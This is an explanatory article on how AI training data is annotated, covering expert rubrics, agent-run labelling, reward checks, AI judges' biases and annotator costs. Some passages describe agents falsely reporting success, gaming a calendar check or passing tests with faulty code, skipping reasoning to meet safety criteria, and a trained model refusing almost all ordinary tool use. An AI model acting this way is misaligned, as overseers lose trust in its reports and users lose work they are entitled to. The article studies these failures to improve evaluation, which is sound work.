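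Answer C shows why experts need to test a rubric. Following C's advice may ruin the jumper, yet it scores higher than an answer that recommends only cold water, which gets 5/12 (0.42). An expert who noticed this could change the penalty to −12, which would lower C's score to 0.

Some projects build such rules into the scoring formula. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) marks certain criteria for agents as non-negotiable, and an agent that breaks one gets a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric. *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases 80% of the reward on the share of criteria met and gives the other 20% only if the agent meets them all. An agent that meets four of five criteria therefore scores 0.64, and one that meets all five scores 1.

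### HealthBench and the limits of expert rubrics

The best-known set of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI made to test how models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who between them had practised in 60 countries, helped define the criteria, write the rubrics and check the grading.

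*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used the rubrics for 3,474 of these conversations. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per conversation, and 30% described something an answer should avoid. Most criteria applied to a single conversation, but 6,152 came from a list of 34 that many conversations share.

Physicians also graded answers against the 34 shared criteria, so their agreement can be measured. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which were graded by two physicians. They judged the criterion met about 77% of the time, so chance would produce about 65% agreement. By my calculation, this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, lower than the 0.46 implied by 73% agreement on preference comparisons.

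Splitting a judgement into criteria therefore does not guarantee agreement. But the shared criteria are broad. One, for example, is whether the answer should have asked for more information, and physicians disagreed on it 30% of the time. Physicians may well agree more often on criteria written for a single conversation.

Models grade the shared criteria about as well as physicians do, though physicians disagree so often that this is not a very demanding standard. The usual measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal importance. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 for GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI chose, almost the same as OpenAI's own figure. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma 4 31B and 0.672 for physicians, each compared with the other physicians who judged the same case.

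Expert rubrics have other faults. Tkachenko and colleagues graded HealthBench's expert-written answers against its own rubrics, and the answers did not score highly. Either the experts left out things that they or their colleagues consider important, or the rubrics include criteria that a good short answer need not meet. The team also dropped the chemistry tasks from ProfBench, another expert-written set, because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be.

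### What happens when a model writes the rubric

Models can write rubrics in seconds, but RubricBench shows how much can go wrong. The researchers collected pairs of answers in which the worse one was often longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which a correct conclusion could hide faulty reasoning. They then gave human and model judges one of two rubrics for 100 of these pairs and counted how often the judges picked the better answer:

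| Judge | Human-written rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. People using a rubric written without Gemini's help did much better than Gemini did using its own rubric, so the quality of the rubric mattered more than who applied it. The experiment did not test people without a rubric, so it cannot show whether the model-written rubrics misled people or just failed to help them.

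On the full set, seven models scored between 22 and 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they had generated themselves. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly made little difference. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% scored better under it. Model-written rubrics contained at most 54% of the criteria in the human experts' rubrics, and between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched none of the experts' criteria. The comparison treats the experts' list as complete, so some of the unmatched criteria may have been sensible.

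Even a good rubric doesn't prevent every mistake. In one case, a model judge flagged that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still chose that answer because its explanation of the problem was better.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

Rubricon tries to give the model some of the evidence that an expert gets from testing a rubric. It starts with sample answers from a strong model and a weak one, and has a model write five draft rubrics. It keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the strong answers from the weak ones, then improves it in two stages:

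- **Adding criteria.** The system borrows useful criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers every request in the task. It also has a model write bad answers that might slip past the rubric, and answers that meet every criterion. Another model looks for faults in both, and these become new criteria.
- **Removing criteria.** The system drops a criterion if weak answers meet it more often than strong ones by over 10 percentage points, or if an evasive answer could satisfy it.

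Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to each task by Rubricon's scores and by the scores from expert-written rubrics. Over four sets of tasks, the correlation between the rankings averaged 0.428, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. Among RubricBench pairs whose scores were not nearly equal, Rubricon chose the better answer 59.8% of the time. Its lead of half a percentage point over the next best method was within the margin of error.

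The rubrics were still useful for training. A model trained on Rubricon's rubrics for HealthBench scored 20.5% higher on the physicians' rubrics for new conversations than it had before training, and 4.5% higher than a model trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. The researchers did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse Rubricon's are for training. They tested only single answers in English, and recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

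*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) applies generated rubrics to agents. A model reads the description of a type of task and chooses five qualities to judge. For repairing software, these include understanding the problem, finding the right files and keeping the change small. The model also describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and a judge then scores every step of the run on every quality. A developer can set a minimum for each quality as well as for the total. The minimum for each quality catches an agent that scores 5, 5 and 1 on three qualities, even though its average of 3.7 looks acceptable.

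Ding compared the scores with those of three human annotators. The correlation was 0.79 for web tasks and 0.77 on average over three sets of tasks, against 0.62 for a model judging without a rubric. On the web tasks, a judge that used the same generic criteria for every task and as many model calls reached 0.68, so most of the improvement seems to come from fitting the criteria to the task. However, the automatic checks on each rubric cover only its form, such as whether the weights add up to 1, so they would not catch an irrelevant or wrong criterion. The results also concern agent runs, so they do not show how much of the gap on RubricBench this method would close.

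### What annotators record about an agent's run

An agent trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent thought, did and observed. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a boiler inspection in their email and add it to their calendar. An annotator might label the run like this:

| Step | What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the mailbox for "boiler inspection" | Correct |
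| 2 | Clicked the wrong button and archived another email | Action error, with a side effect |
| 3 | Opened the right email, which gave the date as 14 May | Correct |
| 4 | Created a calendar entry for 15 May | Memory error |
| 5 | Reported that the inspection was in the calendar | False claim of success |

The outcome is a failure because the date is wrong, even though the last screen shows a calendar entry and the agent reports success. An annotator who looked only at the end could easily accept the run. The outcome label is enough to test an agent, but developers can use the step labels to find what to fix. The archived email needs its own label because archiving it would matter to the user even if the date had been right.

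Labelling every step takes far more work than labelling the outcome. Scoring each step of a 20-step run on five qualities, as AdaRubric does, requires 100 judgements, which helps explain why Ding gives this job to a model. It can also be unclear whether a step is wrong. An agent that opens the wrong menu and immediately closes it has wasted a step, but may have needed to look there to find the right one.

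### How OSReward labels whole runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of runs of up to 100 steps by agents operating websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and their colleagues rejected nearly half as ambiguous, impossible or unsuited to the software. One to three agents attempted each remaining task, and an automated filter discarded runs that had failed for outside reasons, such as a website blocking the agent.

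Six computer science graduate students tried out the software themselves, then labelled the remaining 1,128 runs. Three of them independently judged each run on a custom-built website that replayed it step by step, showing every screenshot, thought and action. They had to write down their reasons, which discouraged hasty decisions and gave reviewers something to examine. Under one strict rule, even a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it or already knew it instead of finding it in the software.

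All three annotators agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and settled each verdict by discussion rather than by majority vote. They removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. Labelling and review took about 800 hours, or roughly 43 minutes per run in total for the three annotators and any reviewers.

Any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, which they call "calibrated". If the first labels were split between success and failure in about the same proportions as the final ones, the ordinary formula for alpha gives about 0.66. That is still better than the agreement on most preference comparisons, probably because judging whether an agent completed a task depends more on fact than on taste. The reviewers still found 18 wrong labels when they rechecked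 373 runs for a set of especially difficult cases.

For each failure, annotators recorded one or more types of error:

- In a reasoning or planning error, the agent understands what is on the screen but plans badly, repeats itself or stops too early.
- In an action error, it has the right plan but clicks or types the wrong thing.
- In a perception error, it misreads the screen or misses a warning.
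- In a memory error, it forgets or contradicts something it found earlier.

Reasoning and planning errors occurred in 86% of the failed runs. For successful runs, annotators scored efficiency and side effects on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. A run gets 1 for side effects if the agent changed nothing beyond what the task required, 0.5 for a minor change that it reversed or that hardly matters, and 0 for lasting harm, such as deleting an email it had only been asked to read. Only one successful run received a 0, and the team removed it. Agents that fail can also do damage, but annotators did not score failed runs for side effects, so the archived email in the boiler example would have gone unrecorded.

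The team used these labels to test 27 models as judges. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of the difficult ones. In about two-thirds of all the models' mistakes, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made almost no difference. The judges seem to have relied largely on the agent's own account, so a false claim of success can mislead them.

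### Building places to practise

An agent can learn from its own attempts if it has an environment to practise in and a program that checks the result. People who know the work also build these environments. For the boiler task, they would fill a mailbox with the right email and several similar ones, add appointments to a calendar, and write a program that inspects both after each run.

Writing the check is the hard part. Suppose it looks for a calendar entry on 14 May with "boiler" in the title. An agent could pass by adding such an entry to every day in May, without opening the email. If it tried this during training, the reward would reinforce the behaviour. The programming model in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to pass two simple tests with faulty code. A better check would require exactly one new entry and no other changes, which would also catch the archived email.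 But it would be too strict if it rejected a correct entry called "Heating engineer". Whoever writes the check therefore needs to try it on unusual correct results as well as on attempts to cheat.

Sun and colleagues equipped their Ubuntu computer with about 30 applications and hundreds of real files of each common type. On the phones, they added browsing histories, decoy messages and files with confusingly similar names. To get enough tasks for training, they had a model write the tasks and the checks. A second model reviewed them, and software removed near-duplicates and ran each check to make sure it worked. Running a check can show that it crashes, but not that it accepts wrong results.

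Loye and colleagues trained agents to use tools safely in 82 environments taken from existing datasets. A model wrote the tasks and rubrics, and ordinary code checked nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent had called a required tool. The reward ran from −1 to 1, before subtracting 0.6 if the agent left out its reasoning. They found this penalty necessary because agents could skip the reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

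Their results also show that a single measure can mislead. One model's average score for risky behaviour fell from 54.8% to 11.8% after training with DPO, but only to 24.8% with their own method. However, the DPO-trained model had almost completely stopped working, which left it few chances to do anything dangerous. It scored 0.2% on a test of ordinary tool use, compared with 82.5% for the model trained with their method.

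Tasks also need to be realistic and suitably difficult. In ARISE-RL, the model that writes tasks must call a tool before it writes any criterion about that tool's output, so that it does not require information the tool cannot provide. Removing this rule lowered the trained agent's success rate on travel planning from 59.9% to 54.9%. The task-writing model receives the highest reward for tasks that the agent completes in four of eight attempts, since an agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes.

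In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues compared the best model judges with the automatic checks in existing tests of desktop agents, and the two disagreed on roughly a quarter of the runs. Some of those disagreements may be the judges' mistakes, but others may come from faulty checks or ambiguous tasks, and a person has to determine which.

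## How much of the annotation can AI models do?

Models can already produce most of the labels in a preference dataset, and people label questions with checkable answers better with a model's help than alone. Knowing when the models' labels are right is harder. AI judges agree with each other more than people do, but this may only be because they share the same biases. To find those biases, developers need labels from people who have not secretly used a model.

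### Four ways to divide the work

Each arrangement below starts with a prompt and two answers.

| Arrangement | Steps for a preference comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts and a person corrects | The model suggests the better answer, and an annotator confirms or changes the choice | Annotators confirm wrong suggestions |
| People label a sample and a model extends it | Annotators label some pairs, and the model labels the rest after training on those pairs or seeing them as examples | The sample misses some kinds of prompt |
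| A model labels alone | People write principles, and the model chooses the answer that fits them better | Nobody notices the model's biases |
| A model passes hard cases to people | The model labels every pair and estimates its confidence, and annotators relabel the doubtful ones | Nobody sees the confident mistakes |

Projects often combine these methods. For example, SAM 3's AI verifiers were trained on people's decisions on a sample, and people still corrected the masks that failed the check.

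Having a model pass only the hard cases to human annotators works well if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pairs and is right on 95% of the 700 it is confident about, but only 60% of the other 300. Alone, it gets 665 + 180 = 845 right. If annotators who are right 85% of the time label the 300 doubtful pairs instead, the total rises to 665 + 255 = 920. The real gain would probably be smaller, because pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. The model's 35 confident mistakes also remain, so annotators should check a random sample of the confident pairs.

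### Correcting a model's draft

Whether a model's draft saves time depends on what the annotator has to correct. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested drafts on two kinds of work at Meta. In one experiment, 46 annotators classified comments on social media posts. Half saw labels that a small Llama model had preselected, with its confidence in each. They worked 12% faster than the other half, and both groups were about 96% accurate.

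In the other experiment, annotators wrote answers to questions about 714 images. One group could press a button to get an answer from Llama 3, which they were supposed to use as a starting point. They took 23% longer than the group without it, and their answers were 39% longer. Auditors compared the two groups' answers without knowing which was which. The model's help improved accuracy on questions about text in an image. But on questions about a whole scene, the answers written with help were less accurate in 47% of comparisons and more accurate in only 13%. Some annotators had included details that the model had invented.

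An annotator can change a pre-selected label with one click, but to check a draft they have to read several paragraphs and verify every claim. The annotators were also new to the tool, and today's models make fewer such mistakes, so the results might be better now.

Drafts cause a different problem when the labels are a matter of opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Model suggestions did not make annotators faster, but did make them more confident. Annotators followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers used these labels to test models, the models' scores rose. Testing a model on labels that people made by correcting its drafts therefore partly compares the model with itself. The SAM 2 team avoided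 this by outlining the objects in its test videos without SAM 2's help.

### Extending a human sample to millions of pairs

The most detailed account of people and models sharing preference labelling is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The team collected 40 million labelled pairs from public sources and selected 26 million to train reward models. Models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and the existing labels varied in quality.

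The team first built up a set of about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Models described each pair, including the type of task, whether the choice was objective or subjective, and what a good answer needed.
2. For a sample of pairs, annotators corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer. They could use search engines and AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Their choices became the gold labels.
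3. The team trained a reward model on pairs that models had labelled, and tested it on the gold labels.
4. For each mistake, software looked for up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked data. It also looked for some pairs similar to those the reward model had judged correctly but with little confidence.
5. Several AI models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and software combined their choices.

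No annotators took part in the next stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs. The team trained a second reward model on the gold labels alone. Software kept a pair's existing label if it matched the judgment of this model and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the labels kept. The team also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs, and people agreed with 92% of the reversals.

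Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs.

The small share of human work greatly improved the reward model. In a single-round test, adding pairs filtered by people raised its average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for pairs filtered by models alone. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, the reward model scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it.

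### Why a model's help matters most for checkable questions

Liu and colleagues also had the gold pairs labelled again in four ways, and measured how often the new labels matched the gold ones:

| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and models together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

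Working with models raised people's agreement with the gold labels by six points on objective pairs, but by only one point on subjective ones. Suppose two answers give different results for a Python function. An annotator who can't program may choose the answer with the clearer explanation, but a model can run the function and show the result. The annotator can then check that the model tested what the user asked about. People and models tend to make different mistakes on objective pairs, so each can catch some of the other's. If the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the model can only add another opinion, because there is nothing to run or look up.

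The comparison is biased towards the combined methods, because the people who made the gold labels had also used AI tools. When an unaided annotator disagreed with a gold label, the annotator may sometimes have been right. A separate experiment avoids this problem by measuring the reward models trained on the labels. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw AI models' descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 points when they also used search engines and AI models.

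### Models that label from written principles

Anthropic's constitutional AI paper, published in December 2022, popularised the idea that a model could label preferences without people judging each pair. People wrote a short list of principles, which Anthropic called a constitution. A model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained it on the results. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted one of the principles. The researchers used these choices to train the reward model to recognise harmless answers, but still used comparisons made by people for helpfulness.

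UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, applied AI feedback more broadly. GPT-4 scored several models' answers to each prompt for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and developers turned the scores into preference pairs. Some methods need no judge. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one that assumes a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. Another has a model follow a principle in one answer and violate it in the other.

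In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) automated nearly the whole process of building a preference dataset for Chinese, which has few public ones. Models wrote prompts on 724 university subjects, 65 models answered each prompt, and software selected five varied answers. GPT-4 compared these in pairs, scoring each answer for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The answer with the higher average score became the preferred one.

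To check the labels, three PhD students and six models judged the same 300 pairs:

| Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77% to 80% |
| A person and a model | 74% to 90% |
| Two models | 90% to 96% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. But the study had no answer key, so the high agreement between models is not evidence of accuracy. Two judges that always choose the longer answer will always agree, but they are right only when the longer answer is better. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share subtler biases of this kind. The students could also call a tie, which probably lowered their agreement, whereas a model's averaged scores would rarely be exactly equal.

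Models and people agreed 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for two people. The models may have made fewer mistakes than individual students, or they may have learned the majority's taste. Agreement rates alone don't show which explanation is right, and the same is true for human annotators.

### Order, length and a judge's own answers

AI judges often give a higher score to the answer in a particular position. Jin and colleagues therefore had the models judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averaged the scores. Suppose answer A gets 8 and answer B gets 7 when A comes first, but A gets 6 and B gets 8 when B comes first. The averages are 7 for A and 7.5 for B, so B wins. A pair whose winner changes with the order is a good candidate for human review.

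Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a preference for length or attractive formatting, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. RM-Bench tests for this preference by giving some wrong answers a more appealing style. In Liu and colleagues' results, an older 70-billion-parameter reward model was right 80% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 54% when the wrong answer had the more appealing one. Better data reduced the bias in their own 8-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy still fell from 95% to 87%.

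A judge may also prefer its own writing, as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 team noted about GPT-4. TaP was particularly exposed to this risk because the researchers always included GPT-4's answer among the five, to guarantee at least one good one, and used only GPT-4's judgements in the final dataset. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. If it did, the preference labels would have taught other models to write like GPT-4. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk by combining judges from several developers, although a bias that all the judges share would remain.

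### Calibrating a judge against human labels

To calibrate an AI judge, a team measures where the judge's choices differ from people's and then adjusts the judge. Several people independently label a few hundred response pairs from the actual work, without seeing the judge's choices. The team uses some of these pairs to improve the judge and keeps the rest for a final test.

An overall agreement rate can hide a bias, as in this invented example:

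| Pairs | Number | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer | 300 | 92% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 200 | 65% |
| All pairs | 500 | 81% |

The rows above the 81% figure show that the judge favours long answers, even though 81% agreement looks excellent when two people typically agree about three-quarters of the time. The team can change the judge's instructions or add human-labelled examples in which the shorter answer won, then measure again on the pairs it kept back. The team should also break down the results by subject, answer order and the model that wrote each answer.

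If an AI judge's confidence determines which pairs of answers people review, that confidence needs checking too. When the judge reports 90% confidence, people should agree with it about 90% of the time. If they agree only 75% of the time, too many mistakes will pass without review. Calibration can also get worse over time, because a judge that works well on one model's answers may miss the next model's subtler mistakes.

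### When annotators secretly use a model

Calibrating a model judge against human labels fails if the labels actually came from a model. If annotators copied them from the judge, the test would show almost perfect agreement, whatever the judge's biases.

Annotators use AI to do their work even on well-funded projects. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing so. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said many people had been caught, but no one has published how common this is on these or any other large commercial projects.

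The latest measured rates of online workers using AI models to write their answers come from a survey about drones and privacy, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). In July and August 2025, the researchers recruited 150 people from Prolific and 100 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, two online work platforms. They compared the platforms using the standard version of the survey, which about 50 people took on each. They estimated that 8% of these participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used a model for at least one written answer. The samples were small and the researchers could not confirm the cases with certainty, but the large difference suggests that the choice of platform matters a great deal. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated rates of 33% to 46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk.

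*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey, in which 44 of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers had seen signs of model use. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without marking them. These are counts of researchers, not of affected answers, and some researchers may have missed the problem.

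Annotators' behaviour is better evidence of AI use than their prose. Xu and Malkin found that records of copying and pasting were a relatively reliable sign. The signs that researchers in the broader survey mentioned most often were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work. AI-detection software is unreliable, and one document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects to use it. The document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead, and not to tell annotators what made them suspicious.

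These methods are of little use when the annotator only clicks on an answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that compares annotators' choices with each other and with a model's. Among the pairs on which the model chose answer A, an annotator who copies the model will always choose A. Two annotators who read the answers will sometimes choose B, and will tend to do so on the same pairs. Their choices will then match more often than chance would predict, which shows that they contain information the model's labels lack. The method is weaker if annotators copy from a model that the project has not tested, because two people who copy the same model may look like two careful readers.

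Attempts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, they found no cases among 50 people, down from 8%, though the drop could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced model use but lowered the quality of the data. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for OpenAI projects, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete the work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. But a ban does not guarantee careful work. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

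A complete ban on annotators using AI models is not always the best rule. Skywork's annotators used them openly to check facts and code, and their labels improved. A ban makes more sense for matters of taste, or for labels that will be used to test an AI judge, because those require the annotator's own opinion. In either case, the guidelines should list which tools are allowed, and the platform should record when annotators use them.

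### Are human labels becoming unnecessary?

Part of the case for using AI models as annotators is that general-purpose models can judge work that nobody trained them to judge. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. GPT-4.1 picked the better report 92% of the time, while Skywork's reward model did so 68% of the time. A developer could therefore get useful judgements in a new field without first collecting thousands of human comparisons.

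However, the test probably favours such models, because other AI judges scored the reports using detailed rubrics, and people with or studying for a PhD then removed cases in which they completely disagreed with the scores. GPT-4.1 picked the best of three reports only 60% of the time, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its result on pairs does not show that it can judge reports reliably in general.

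Skywork's results suggest that how much of the annotation AI models can do depends on what they are asked to judge. Skywork compared its reward model with a panel of the AI judges it had used for labelling. The panel was better at recognising correct answers (90% against 83%). The reward model, whose training data people had helped to select, was slightly better at predicting which answers people preferred (77% against 76%). The panel's models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, especially on correctness.

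People are still most useful for deciding what counts as good. In *RubricBench* (2026), model judges did much better with human-written rubrics than with their own. The research-report test also relied partly on expert-designed rubrics. A model can apply a rubric thousands of times, but it can't settle whether a chatbot should give short answers or thorough ones. A developer that wants this choice to reflect its users' preferences has to ask some of those users.

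New fields still require some human work, even when a general model judges them well. Skywork's reward model led several tests of ordinary chatbot answers but was wrong on almost a third of the pairs of research reports. Discovering this required a new test and people to check it. Similarly, *OSReward* (2026) used agents' runs that people had already labelled to show that AI judges often accept unfinished tasks.

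Human labels will probably soon be unnecessary as training data for questions that can be settled with a program or a reliable source, apart from spot checks. For preferences, a small set of independent human labels can guide a much larger number of model-made ones. The size of the human set should depend more on how many kinds of task the model handles, and how often the tasks or the models being judged change, than on the amount of training data.

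## Who does the annotation, and what does it cost?

Drawing a box around an object in an image takes seconds and requires care but little education. Writing a difficult task for a language model, with an ideal answer and a rubric, can take a professional several hours. At plausible rates, 10,000 boxes cost about $200 in wages, and 10,000 such tasks cost about $4 million. Developers usually buy this work through specialised companies, and now publish very little about the people who do it.

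### Who does which task

Image projects have traditionally used trained teams or online crowds. A trained team works on one project for weeks or months and learns its guidelines. Crowd workers pick up small tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and many do only a few. Crowds also handle simple text work, such as sorting film reviews, but marking grammatical relations usually takes linguists or specially trained students. Language-model projects still use generalists, but they also hire writers, programmers, doctors and lawyers.

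| Task | Who usually does it | Main skill | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and masks | Trained teams, online crowds | Precision and patience | Overlap with gold outlines |
| Text classes | Online crowds, native speakers | Careful reading | Gold items hidden among the others |
| Spans and relations | Linguists, trained students | Grammar, applying long guidelines | Agreement on a pilot batch |
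| Comparisons | Graduates, programmers, fluent speakers | Checking facts and weighing faults | Agreement with the team's own choices |
| Demonstrations | Writers, subject specialists | Writing and research | Sample answers that staff grade |
| Rubrics | Doctors, lawyers, other professionals | Explaining what makes work good | A trial rubric, tried on good and bad answers |
| Agent runs | People who know the software | Following long records, noticing side effects | Runs with a known outcome |

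The workforce that labels data for a language model can be very small. For WebGPT, OpenAI's model that answers questions with citations, ten freelancers from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 contractors from the annotation company Surge AI provided the rest. The five most active people supplied about half of all the data, so their individual habits affected it far more than any one person's would in a large crowd.

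Most of these contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, but OpenAI did not rely on that. Candidates did a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers read their work. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every annotator. InstructGPT's screening test used the same idea, but this check continued after annotators had started work.

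Companies that recruit thousands of professionals need a faster way to screen them. At Mercor, one of the largest, an AI system interviews applicants, adapting to their field, and staff review the result, according to Fortune (2026). An interview can show whether a lawyer knows the law, but it is weaker evidence that the lawyer can write a criterion for a model to apply or will notice that a persuasive answer is wrong. Credentials have the same limit, since the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench often disagreed with each other. A trial task is better evidence of these skills because it is closer to the actual work.

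Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings. Many therefore have expertise but want a permanent job elsewhere, so they are hard to keep on a long project.

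The workforces also overlap. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes removing strangers from group photographs, marking the moment in a video when a dog barks or a balloon pops, and trying to get language models to write recipes for bombs. Specialists can usually take up image labelling more easily than image labellers can take up specialist work. A lawyer can learn to draw bounding boxes in an afternoon, though they would charge a lawyer's rate, while a skilled image labeller would need much longer to learn to write legal rubrics.

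### What 10,000 items cost

The table below estimates the wages for 10,000 items of each kind. The times for boxes and masks come from *Segment Anything*, those for comparisons and demonstrations from WebGPT, and the time for agent runs from *OSReward*. Both times for conventional text are assumptions. The last row is based on 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI models. It describes a Mercor project in which each task took several hours, and the table uses four.

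| Item | Time per person | People per item | Hours for 10,000 | Hourly pay | Wages for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 7 seconds | 1 | 19 | $10 | $190 |
| Mask drawn by hand | 90 seconds | 1 | 250 | $10 | $2,500 |
| Class of a short text | 20 seconds | 3 | 167 | $10 | $1,700 |
| Names in a sentence | 1 minute | 2 | 333 | $20 | $6,700 |
| Demonstration | 15 minutes | 1 | 2,500 | $45 | $112,500 |
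| Comparison | 10 minutes | 3 | 5,000 | $45 | $225,000 |
| Agent run | 43 minutes in total | 3, plus reviewers | 7,170 | $45 | $323,000 |
| Expert task with answer and rubric | 4 hours | 1 | 40,000 | $100 | $4,000,000 |

The pay rates are assumptions too. The $45 matches the starting rate in a recruiter's copywriting advertisement that led to Mercor, according to 凤凰网. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) gives $100 an hour or more for specialists. The $10 and $20 are rough guesses, because pay for simpler work varies enormously between countries. The totals exclude the cost of writing guidelines, training annotators, software and work that reviewers reject.

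An expert task costs about 20,000 times as much as a bounding box. Higher pay accounts for only a factor of ten, and the rest comes from the longer time the task takes. Cost also depends on how many people label each item. A demonstration takes longer than a comparison but costs half as much here, because one person writes it, while three people make each comparison.

Costs also vary a lot within each row. If a model drafts the masks and people correct them at 14 seconds each, their cost falls from $2,500 to about $390. SAM 2 brought similar savings for video. Comparisons are much quicker when annotators don't have to check sources, which WebGPT's annotators had to do. Choosing between two answers about a wine stain might take one minute, which would cut the total for comparisons to $22,500.

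WebGPT's reward model was trained only on annotators' overall verdicts, although the full procedure first asked them to rate the sources, the support for each claim and several other qualities. For most of the project, these intermediate steps were compulsory only 10% of the time. OpenAI tried training the model to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The steps may still have been worth paying for if they made the final verdicts more careful.

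OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons for WebGPT. At the average time for each, that is about 5,100 hours of work, or $230,000 at $45 an hour. In OpenAI's experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the language model's score by 0.13, which corresponds to people preferring the new answers about 53% of the time. If the trend for comparisons had continued, the next 1.8% would have cost about $160,000 more, and the 1.8% after that twice as much.

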